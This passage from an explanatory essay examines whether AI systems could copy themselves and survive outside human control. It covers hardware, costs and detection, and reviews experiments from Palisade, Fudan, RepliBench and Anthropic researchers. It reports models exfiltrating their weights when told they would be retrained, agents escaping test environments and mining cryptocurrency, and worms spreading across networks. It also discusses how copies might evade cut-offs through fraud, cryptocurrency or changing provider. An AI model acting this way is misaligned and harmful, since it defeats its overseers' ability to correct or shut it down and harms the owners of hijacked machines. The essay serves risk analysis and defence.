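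Today's AI systems would find it difficult to move a frontier model's weights, but they can easily upload a few text files and start a program on a rented server. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free. An agent that needs money might have its owner's card details, or get some through odd jobs, donations or fraud. Each copy may edit its own files, and edits that help a copy spread will become more common, as in natural selection. People who make this argument expect damage comparable to that from computer viruses, well short of a catastrophe, but they expect it sooner than trouble from models that move their own weights.

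The early steps of this argument are sound. The step about selection relies on an analogy with organisms and viruses, and selection would matter only if the copies survived long enough to accumulate useful changes. Their survival would depend on several companies, each of which can withdraw something a copy needs.

| What the copy needs | Who can withdraw it | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
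| A server | The hosting company | The agent moves to another host, or to a network that no single company runs |
| Access to a model | The company that provides the model | The agent changes provider or switches to an open-weight model |
| Money | Banks and payment companies | The agent uses cryptocurrency |

The model provider has the most power of the three. To stop copies that carry their own weights, defenders have to find each one, but a provider that learns to recognise a family of agents can refuse all their requests on the same day, wherever they are. In the earlier formula, this sharply raises d for every copy that uses that provider. Recognising the agents is hard because an agent that calls a language model looks much like any other web application, and millions of legitimate agents make the same kind of calls.

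An agent that moves only its scaffold keeps its instructions but is only as capable as whatever model it can get. If it switches to an open-weight model, somebody still has to run that model on suitable chips. A commercial host can cut the agent off just as a closed provider can, and an agent that avoids commercial hosts needs its own hardware.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on machines it had broken into. It installed a full open-weight model on those with a suitable chip. On weaker machines, including small internet-connected devices, it installed only the scaffold, which sent queries to a model on one of the stronger machines. The worm didn't use any AI company's service, so no company could cut it off. Guan and colleagues add that the network had no single machine whose removal would halt the spread. But the scaffold-only copies depended on the machines with models, so a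 defender who disconnects one of those machines also disables the copies it serves, at least until they find another.

### Would anyone notice the traffic?

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts commenting on the Palisade experiments said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that replicating a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". He thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself currently because it needs too many resources.

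The objection is strong for an organisation that monitors its network and has no reason to move such files. If a server at a law firm starts sending 119 gigabytes to a machine it has never contacted, monitoring software can flag or block the transfer. The objection also applies to a closed frontier model leaving its developer, because the file is very large, the developer knows which machines should hold it, and few employees have a legitimate reason to send it anywhere else.

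An unauthorised copy of a model is harder to detect in data centres that do AI work because, as Air and colleagues point out, large model transfers and new programs serving models are routine there. The agents in their experiments also used several methods of transfer, so a defender could not look for just one. A copy of a large model can run only on machines with suitable chips, and many of those machines are in places where a large model file looks normal.

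Air and colleagues also argue that copies would multiply faster than people could respond. They compare their 30 to 60 minutes per replication with the security firm Mandiant's median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The comparison is probably too pessimistic, because the 10 days cover all kinds of intrusion, and most are less noticeable than a 119-gigabyte transfer. But the response to an alert would have to be automatic, because even the full K3 file can be transferred out in 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

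The objection mostly fails for lighter copies. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is smaller than many video games, and many companies allow downloads from Hugging Face, a well-known site. An agent that moves only its text files produces almost no traffic when it copies itself, although whoever runs the model it uses can still see its later requests. An employee can also carry all of Kimi K3 out of the building on a 2-terabyte drive without sending anything over the network.

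Even if nobody notices a transfer at the time, records of it can help defenders later. Many organisations log how much data their machines exchange and with which other machines, and a one-terabyte transfer stands out in these logs far more than a 50-kilobyte one. Investigators who discover an escaped copy of a large model can use the logs to look for the machine it came from and any others that received the file.

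## What a copy needs in order to run

Premise 2 of the argument from copying is that a copy can run on machines other than the original ones. This is true, but most machines are unsuitable for a large model. A weights file does nothing while it sits on a disk. Running the model takes enough fast memory to hold the weights, processors to do the arithmetic, and electricity. An escaped system usually has to keep paying for these as long as it runs.

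### Why a model has to fit in fast memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to read every parameter used in the calculation. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion parameters per token, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A fast solid-state drive reads around 7 gigabytes per second, so a copy that read its parameters from the drive would need more than 7 seconds per token. An H100 chip reads its own memory at about 3,350 gigabytes per second, which cuts the time to about 0.016 seconds. A long task of a million tokens would therefore take 86 days using the drive and a little over 4 hours using the chip's memory.

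The chip gets this speed from high-bandwidth memory, which sits right beside the processor. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, this memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and three companies make most of it.

Fast memory is needed in practice, though a copy can run slowly without it. A large server without any AI chips can hold two terabytes of ordinary memory and read it at several hundred gigabytes per second. It could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 10 tokens per second at most. AI chips can also do the arithmetic for many tasks each time they read the parameters. The server's ordinary processors would soon fall behind if they tried to do the same.

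### Chips, rent and electricity

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a 1-terabyte model fill 12.5 of them. Newer chips hold more.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips to hold 1 TB | Chips to hold Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 24 GB | 42 | 65 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 20 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 12 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 4 | 6 |

These are minimum figures, because a model also needs working memory for the text it has processed so far in each task. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so a 1-terabyte model would realistically run on two servers. Their 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 280 for working memory.

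The chips can be spread across several machines. An operator can divide the model's layers among them, so that each machine passes only its intermediate results to the next. If those results take up 32 kilobytes per token, an ordinary data-centre link of 1 gigabyte per second can carry about 30,000 tokens per second, probably more than the 16 chips would produce. The delay caused by distance is a bigger problem than bandwidth, because each token has to pass through every machine in turn. With 20 machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds between each, one token takes about a second.

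At Air and colleagues' figure of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, renting 16 would cost $40 to $64 an hour, or roughly $350,000 to $560,000 a year. Prices in large contracts are in a similar range. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, plus part of another. This works out at less than $6 an hour per H100. Rents rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Buying 16 H100s at their launch price of $34,000 each would cost $544,000, not including the servers to house them.

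An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts the total draw of a data centre at roughly twice that of its chips. One copy running on 16 chips would need about 32 kilowatts, or about as much as 25 average American homes. Many small commercial buildings can supply that much, so an electricity bill would not necessarily reveal a single copy.

### How much work a copy could do, and what it would have to earn

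The spare memory limits how many tasks a copy can work on at once. If each task needs 10 gigabytes, 280 gigabytes is enough for 28 tasks. If the copy works on all 28 around the clock, it puts in as many hours each week as about 118 people with 40-hour jobs. Its work might be worth much less than theirs if it makes mistakes that nobody corrects, or more if it works faster than people. A reasonable guess is that a copy of a capable model could do the work of between dozens and a few hundred people.

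On these assumptions, the copy covers its rent if each task brings in about $1.40 to $2.30 an hour, which is far below any professional wage. But the copy would also have to find customers or victims, receive the money and keep the account open, all without being a legal person. It could do honest freelance work under a false identity, or turn to fraud and theft.

Income also limits how fast the copies can multiply. Suppose each new copy needs a month's rent in advance, and the existing copies pay it by pooling whatever they earn beyond their own rent. If each copy earns twice its rent, the population doubles every month. If each earns 10% more than its rent, the population grows by 10% a month and takes a little over 7 months to double. When the only limit was a 1-gigabit connection, the number of stored K3 files doubled every 3.5 hours.

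Even if the number of copies doubled only once a month, one copy would become 4,096 within a year. These would need about 65,000 H100s, which would cost $1.4 to $2.3 billion a year to rent. The copies would also be offering the output of almost half a million workers, or stealing its equivalent. The thousandth copy seems unlikely to earn as much as the first, especially if the copies all tried the same few schemes and banks learned to recognise them.

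A copy that runs on captured machines, like the worm that Guan and colleagues built, needs no money for rent, but it does need a victim who owns enough AI chips and does not notice that they are in use. Such victims are harder to find when chips are scarce. In May, CNAS (2026), an American think tank on security policy, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, with demand exceeding supply. An owner who could rent out 16 H100s for $40 an hour has a good reason to check how they are being used.

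### Why training takes so many more chips

To produce a token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. Training takes about six per token, because it also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, and it covers an enormous amount of text:

operations for training ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

Training a model that uses 104 billion parameters at a time on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. The 16 chips that can run the finished model would take about 93 years to train it, while 10,000 chips would take about 54 days.

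Because of this gap, Barnett wants to restrict training and, if possible, avoid ever restricting inference. A cluster of 10,000 H100s and its cooling draw some 20 megawatts, and few organisations can afford one. To keep people from running a dangerous model that already exists, a government would have to gather and monitor even the small clusters. It would also need either a way to detect forbidden uses of the chips or proof that they ran only approved models.

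Inspectors can also miss far fewer chips if the aim is to prevent copies from running rather than to prevent a large training run. Suppose they found 99% of a world stock of 20 million H100s. It would be hard to assemble 10,000 of the missing 200,000 in one place for a training run without anyone noticing, but all 200,000, scattered in groups of 16, could run 12,500 copies.

The gap could narrow. Companies and smaller groups are publishing methods for training one model across many separate clusters, which would make hidden training easier. On the other hand, many models now perform better when given more computing time on a problem. Barnett points out that a model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of computing time may need a large cluster, which governments might already be monitoring.

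### How many chips there are and who has them

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two. By the end of 2025, the five largest chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks 12 to 16 million of those were already in operation. The total sold had tripled during 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth for 2026, which would bring it to around 60 million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

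Ownership of the world's AI computing power is concentrated, and became more so during 2024 and 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63% of it in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about a quarter of the total to Google and just over 5% to all Chinese companies combined.

The remaining share, a little under a quarter, was almost 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to run about 300,000 copies of a 1-terabyte model. Much of it is in large data centres, such as those of cloud companies outside the top five and of xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired. But Epoch AI has no full breakdown, and assigns a "significant minority" of the world's AI computing power to other customers. Public information about individual sites is even less complete, and the dataset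 behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only 10–20% of world capacity.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can escape official notice. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be enough to run about 41,000 copies. Most of these chips presumably have owners who want to use them, so they are not sitting idle for an escaped system to take. But a buyer with money and helpers can evidently get chips that the authorities are trying to withhold.

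The counts for large data centres are not entirely reassuring either, because most of the big five rent their chips to outsiders. A copy could run in one of the most closely managed buildings in the world as an ordinary customer. The owner could switch it off at once, but only after realising what it was. The counts also omit gaming cards, which are much more widely dispersed. A room with 42 of them could hold a 1-terabyte model, and small models can run on household devices.

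### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents for dangerous abilities, set out a threat model in November 2024 for "rogue replication", in which AI systems support themselves outside human control. It found no decisive barrier to this, though it then gave the threat a lower priority. A later METR evaluation defines rogue replication as AI systems being able to "acquire, maintain, and evade shutdown of the resources they need" to operate independently of people.

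Getting a few servers is probably the easiest part. Some companies rent out machines with eight H100s and barely check who their customers are, and an agent with money could also pay people to buy hardware for it. Keeping the servers running takes more skill, since chips fail, software breaks and bills have to be paid. Evading shutdown is harder still. If the copies were divided into many separate groups, the rest might survive the discovery of any one group, as some criminal networks have. But each group would then need the skill to manage its own finances, security and repairs.

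A decent software engineer could do most of these jobs individually, but an escaped system would have to do all of them for months, with few serious mistakes, while police and fraud investigators looked for it.

In late 2025, METR judged that AI systems were not yet reliable enough for rogue replication, which it called "very unlikely" before April 2026. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes. Even on an aggressive extrapolation, METR expected this figure to stay below 20 hours until April 2026, so models would still fail at least half the time on the hardest tasks it considered. One of these was setting up a language model to run on hardware that sometimes fails, which an escaped copy would need to do. METR also noted that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on tests.

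This forecast covered about six months and assumed no sudden jump in progress. It relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, which also reviewed and approved the report before publication. That period has ended and models have improved considerably, so the forecast is no longer evidence that current systems would fail.

METR's more recent work concerns systems that have not left their developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents they used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that works on its own without people knowing. Such agents would not have to rent chips or earn money, because they would run on their developer's hardware and the developer would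 pay for the electricity.

### Would escaped systems matter?

The main argument for giving rogue replication a low priority is that escaped copies would have little computing power compared with AI companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A thousand escaped copies running on 16 H100s each would have 16,000, or about 1% of the later figure. To keep that share, they would have to increase their computing power as fast as OpenAI did, by about 12% a month.

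Meanwhile, the developers would be training better models. The escaped copies could pool their 16,000 H100s and train a model like the one in the earlier calculation in about 34 days, if all the chips were in one place. But they could not use those chips to earn money during training, and a cluster that large would be much easier to find. They could also switch to a newer open-weight model when someone released one. That would keep them roughly up to date, although, as with any agent that moves only its scaffold, the new model might not share the old one's goals.

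Sceptics add that a system needs fairly little skill to survive on rented servers, and much more to cause a catastrophe, for instance through expert hacking. It could be capable of the first for a long time without being capable of the second. Barnett agrees that some systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. A larger population of copies is also harder to hide, because it makes more payments, uses more chips and leaves more traces.

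Those who take the threat more seriously often concede most of this. They do not expect escaped systems to get even 5% of the world's AI chips, and they think these systems would fare worse as manufacturers and governments handled newer chips more carefully. But they claim that a population of roughly human-level systems might be very hard to remove completely, even with a concerted effort. It could do damage without outcompeting OpenAI, just as a criminal group can do damage with a smaller budget than the police. A few thousand H100s could supply more skilled labour than any criminal group has had.

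A government-imposed slowdown in AI development could weaken the argument from computing power, which assumes that the leading developers keep growing. If OpenAI had stopped at 1.7 million H100s, a population of escaped copies that started with 16,000 H100s and grew by 10% a month would catch up in about four years. Without the slowdown, it would never catch up at that rate.

Cutting off escaped AI systems would be harder than restraining the largest AI companies. The companies are few, have known addresses and obey court orders. Cutting off escaped systems would require action against many small clusters, some of them in countries that had not joined an agreement to restrain AI and might welcome the business. Sceptics reply that a world able to agree on restraining the companies could also agree to cut off escaped systems. They are partly right, since rules on who may buy or rent chips would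 hinder both. One participant in the debate guessed that having powerful AI systems at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to succeed. Escaped systems could do this harm without ever becoming the most capable ones.

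## Experiments in which AI systems copied themselves

An AI system could escape without a person stealing its weights if it can get onto another machine, copy its weights there and run them. Since late 2024, several research groups have tested whether AI systems can do this, and the success rates have risen quickly. The researchers prepared the machines, and in most of the tests they told the system to copy itself.

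### Ability and tendency

Air and colleagues distinguish a system's ability to replicate (how often it succeeds if it tries) from its tendency to replicate (how often it tries without being told to). If a criminal group releases an AI worm, only the ability matters, because the group instructs the worm to replicate. A system that spreads on its own initiative needs both.

An AI system's ability to copy itself is not a good guide to its tendency to do so, and its tendency is not a good guide to its ability. Most software engineers could copy a model to a rented server, but very few have ever wanted to do it in secret. Nearly all the experiments measure ability because it is easier to test. Researchers can give a system the same instruction a hundred times and count the successes, but a tendency may appear only in circumstances that nobody thought to set up.

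### The Fudan studies and RepliBench

Several international statements on AI safety had listed self-replication as a red line, something AI systems should never be able to do. In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models could already do it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. Both were open-weight models, much less capable than the best models of the time.

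The copies were on a separate filesystem, a separate area of storage that may be on the same computer. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, an essay that appeared a few weeks later, found statistical gaps in the work. It also suggested that if even weak models can replicate, researchers can study how this happens in controlled experiments on models of different strengths.

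In a second Fudan study, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5 32B, with a simple scaffold. The model replicated itself in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues point out that the agent had direct access to the target machine from the start. The Fudan results therefore show that fairly weak models could install and start a copy once they were on a suitable machine, but not that they could get onto one.

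In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into parts. An agent has to obtain a model's weights, obtain resources such as money and computing power, set up a copy on new machines, and keep that copy running. The seven leading models tested did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud companies' websites. They did worse at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines. One of the harder tasks, "Recursive Replication", requires an agent to place copies on a network of machines and then checks whether a copy can do the same.

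In the best-known RepliBench result, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. This is weaker than it sounds, because the model had ten attempts at each task and passed if any one of them worked. A model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts will pass a task about half the time under this rule. Ten attempts may be a fair allowance for an escaped system that can try again without penalty, but it is too generous if the first failure alerts somebody.

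AISI did not claim that a model able to do each part of replication could do the whole task. A model that completes each of eight steps 90% of the time would complete all eight in a row 43% of the time. It would also have to remember what it learned in earlier steps. According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but these figures also come from separate tasks.

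### Palisade's end-to-end test

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested taking over a computer and copying a model onto it as one task. Their main experiment used pairs of software containers, which are walled-off environments that share one server but behave like separate computers. An agent in one container received a single prompt telling it to take control of the other and install a complete working copy of a model there, including the scaffold, and then worked without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

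The targets were deliberately easy. Each had one simple weakness, none of the security software that a company would normally use, and the AI chips and disk space that the copy needed. The prompt also included each target's address.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
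| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

The rates that exclude refusals measure ability better, because a model that refuses might have succeeded if it had tried. Refusals also offer little protection. The same Qwen model refused 62% of the time in one set of runs and never in another, and refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

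Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly lie anywhere between 65% and 90%, but chance cannot explain such a large difference. Nearly all of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run, but then usually failed to transfer the weights or start the model. In runs without refusals, Opus 4.5 transferred the weights 86% of the time but got a working model only 16% of the time. Opus 4.6 added the skills of a competent system administrator, which developers will keep improving because paying customers want them. Both companies have since released considerably stronger models, so the rates for current systems are probably higher.

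However, the Claude and GPT models did not copy themselves. Their weights stay on their developers' servers, where the agents could not reach them. Air and colleagues instead gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install, in order to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a different model. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to obtain its own weights. Only the Qwen models replicated themselves, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

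### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could repeat the process, which it would have to do for the system to keep spreading. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The later rounds started from saved images of containers that earlier copies had set up, and each used a different kind of target.

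In a separate test, the researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It copied itself to the American machine and started an agent there. That agent copied itself to the Finnish machine, and the Finnish copy then copied itself to the Indian one. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the copy in India was working and could have continued.

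The chain shows that such a sequence can happen, but it gives little evidence of how often. If each step succeeds a third of the time, as in the single-copy test of the same model, three in a row will succeed about once in 27 attempts.

A low success rate would not necessarily stop the copies from spreading, because each copy can keep trying. A copy that makes ten attempts a day and succeeds in 9% of them produces an average of 0.9 new copies a day (b = 0.9 in the earlier formula). The copies would then multiply unless defenders removed each one within about 1.1 days on average. But this assumes a steady supply of targets as easy as Palisade's, all with suitable AI chips. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory, but they did not test this.

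Guan and colleagues tested a worm on a more realistic network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices. They gave the network weaknesses that are common in real companies. The worm, which also ran on an open-weight model, had to find its own targets. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4 of them, with chains of copies up to seven generations long.

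Almost nine in ten of the machines the worm controlled therefore ended up with a copy, a much better rate than Palisade's open-weight models achieved. This is partly because many of the worm's copies were only scaffolds, which are far easier to install than a 119-gigabyte model. The scaffold's design may explain the rest of the difference. Air and colleagues used general-purpose agent programs, while Guan and colleagues built one specially. Guan and colleagues argue that a small model reasons well enough for the job but lacks specialist knowledge, so their scaffold supplies that knowledge when the model needs it. They have withheld the details to keep criminals from using them. If they are right, testing a model with an ordinary scaffold can badly underestimate what it could do with a better one.

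The worm went from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling roughly every 1.6 days. It was not designed to hide or cover its tracks, and a stealthier worm might last longer on a defended network. But nobody was trying to remove the copies in this experiment or in the Palisade runs. These experiments measure b under favourable conditions, with d, the rate of removal, at zero, so they do not show whether R would be above 1 on a network with active defenders.

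### Models on television boxes

Large models need AI chips, so defenders know roughly where to look for them. On 12 October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic questioned how long this will remain true. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argued that small models may be "months away" from being able to spread across cheap household devices. They reported three main experiments, each covering a different part of the claim.

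The first experiment tested whether a small model can work with unfamiliar hardware, where missing drivers and incompatible software often cause people to fail too. A model with 9 billion parameters had to get another model running on nine kinds of machine, and it succeeded on eight. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study, the model being installed was Llama 3.1 8B, and the machines included a small hobbyist board, a Mac and a computer with a gaming graphics card.

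The second experiment tested whether weak devices can run a useful model. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the boxes cost about $55 each and that none had enough memory for the whole model, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The researchers gave each box a few of the model's layers, and together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

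At 0.39 tokens per second, a task of a million tokens would take 30 days, compared with about four hours for a much larger model on AI chips. If setting up one new copy took 50,000 tokens, the model would need about a day and a half just to write them, which fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the number of copies of such a replicator would take days to double.

The boxes were all on one local network, but few homes have 15 of them. Connecting boxes in different homes over the internet would slow the model relatively little, because the boxes are already so slow. With a delay of 50 milliseconds between each pair, 15 boxes would lose about three-quarters of a second per token, reducing the speed from 0.39 to about 0.30 tokens per second. Reliability would be a bigger problem. If someone unplugs a box, the model loses the layers stored on it and stops until another device takes them over.

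A large captured network would still have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of devices that criminals controlled remotely, included more than 2 million machines at its peak, many of them cheap television boxes. In groups of 15, these could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 reports an estimate that the copies would together produce 80,000 tokens per second, equal to the output of 40 H100 chips. Multiplying 133,000 by the measured 0.39 tokens per second per copy gives only 52,000, or about 26 H100s at the same ratio. On either figure, 2 million captured devices would produce less than a few ordinary AI servers. They could do damage in other ways, as botnets already do without AI, but they would be poorly suited to competing with an AI company.

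The third experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread between computers. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, cut them off from the outside world and put the worm on one of them. Its task was to find the other machines and set up a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

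The small models improved when one copy could leave notes for the next. In the first generation, 45% of attempts to set up a model succeeded, and in later generations up to 84% did. No weights changed, so the improvement came entirely from the notes, which were text files a few pages long. In an escaped population, b could therefore rise over time without any training.

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. A model that matched GLM-5.2 on a simplified test would still face several obstacles, and Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

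One of those obstacles is that a model can run on a device without working reliably on it. After reading the study, Saxton (2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*) tried a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then gave a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one evening's trial of a very small model, and the 26-billion-parameter model is much better, but an AI system copying itself has to get hundreds of such commands right without anyone to correct it.

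### The sceptics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion the day after the study came out. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." According to Nolan, Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login.

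The objection that GLM-5.2 was instructed to spread is a good reply to claims that it tends to spread on its own, but a person who releases a worm can give the same instructions. The missing login is a more serious limitation. Zhou and Freeman accept it and describe their success rate as an upper bound for real devices. The real rate depends on how many household devices are equally open, and the size of Kimwolf suggests that a great many are poorly secured.

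Another limitation is a stronger reason to doubt that this was self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because the imitation devices were too small for it. The model it installed on them had only 8 billion parameters. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread. The experiments differ a good deal on this point.

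| Experiment | Model in charge | Where it ran | Model it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, open-weight models | Qwen | The researchers' machine, then each machine it captured | Itself |
| Air and colleagues, closed models | Claude or GPT | Its developer's servers | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Guan and colleagues | An open-weight model | Captured machines with an AI chip | Itself |
| Zhou and Freeman, spread test | GLM-5.2 | A separate server | An 8-billion-parameter model |

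The experiments in which models really copied themselves all used machines with AI chips, and the experiment with household devices used a model in charge that could not have run on them. None of these studies had a model copy itself onto household devices. Zhou and Freeman in effect predict that a model small enough to run on such devices will soon be capable enough to be in charge.

The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at *The Register*, made objections similar to Kurtzer's. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, drew a milder lesson, calling the study a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. His reading seems better. Success on this kind of task has previously gone from rare to routine within a year, as the Claude results show, though the experiments don't show that rogue AI is about to spread to television boxes.

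### How the picture changed during 2026

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The evidence on replication published by then came from tests of separate steps, like RepliBench, or from experiments that gave the agent access to the target in advance. Within four months, Air and colleagues had published an experiment in which an agent completed the full sequence of breaking into a target and copying itself there, and Guan and colleagues had observed a worm doing the same for a week on a mixed network.

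These results make the earlier evidence on replication out of date, but they do not refute the report's judgement. People would lose control only if a system could also survive attempts to remove it, and none of the experiments included such attempts.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave replication less weight in their release rules just as models were becoming good at it. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved replication from the list of abilities it tracks before releasing a model to a list of research topics, so a high score no longer delays a release. There is a case for these changes, since copying is harmless by itself and the worst outcomes also require other abilities.

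### Copying without being told

There is less evidence on whether AI systems will try to copy themselves, and the results depend heavily on the situation. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Also in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights out, the model did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The large difference suggests that the model was reacting to the prospect of retraining rather than showing a general tendency to copy itself.

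Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a more ordinary situation. They gave AI agents access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves. An agent that does this may be trying to do its job. If an operator tells it to keep a service running and the service is overloaded, starting more copies is an obvious solution, and human engineers routinely set up software to do so automatically. This could be the most likely way for unrequested copies to appear, though they would start on the operator's own machines.

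AISI, by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own evaluations through 2025, even as AI systems became more able to do so. Air and colleagues take this as a sign that current systems may not have a lasting motive to replicate. They also expect training agents for longer tasks to favour such a motive, because an agent with a distant goal does better if it keeps running and controls more resources. The results so far do not settle whether training produces this motive.

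Testing can also miss a rare tendency. If a model attempts to copy itself once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that a thousand test runs will include no attempts. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day would then have about 100 attempts daily, and would need monitoring to detect them.

### Outside the laboratory

Confirming a case outside a laboratory would require evidence that an AI system, without human help, had set up a working copy of itself on a machine whose owner had not agreed to it. Palisade's chain across four countries ran in a setting close to this, on commercial machines connected by the public internet, but the researchers had rented all four machines and prepared the targets.

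Some incidents have involved parts of self-replication without producing a copy. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that escaped its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining uses computing power to earn money, which an escaped system would need, but it does not copy the agent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also escaped a test environment, but Air and colleagues note that it did not transfer its weights or replicate.

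Even a real case of self-copying could be hard to recognise. If investigators found an open-weight model running on a hacked server, a human intruder might have installed it by hand, or an agent might have installed it on a human's orders. To tell which had happened, investigators would need records of the agent's instructions and actions from the machine it came from, but whoever launched the agent would have good reason to delete them.

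## Keeping a model on the machines where it belongs

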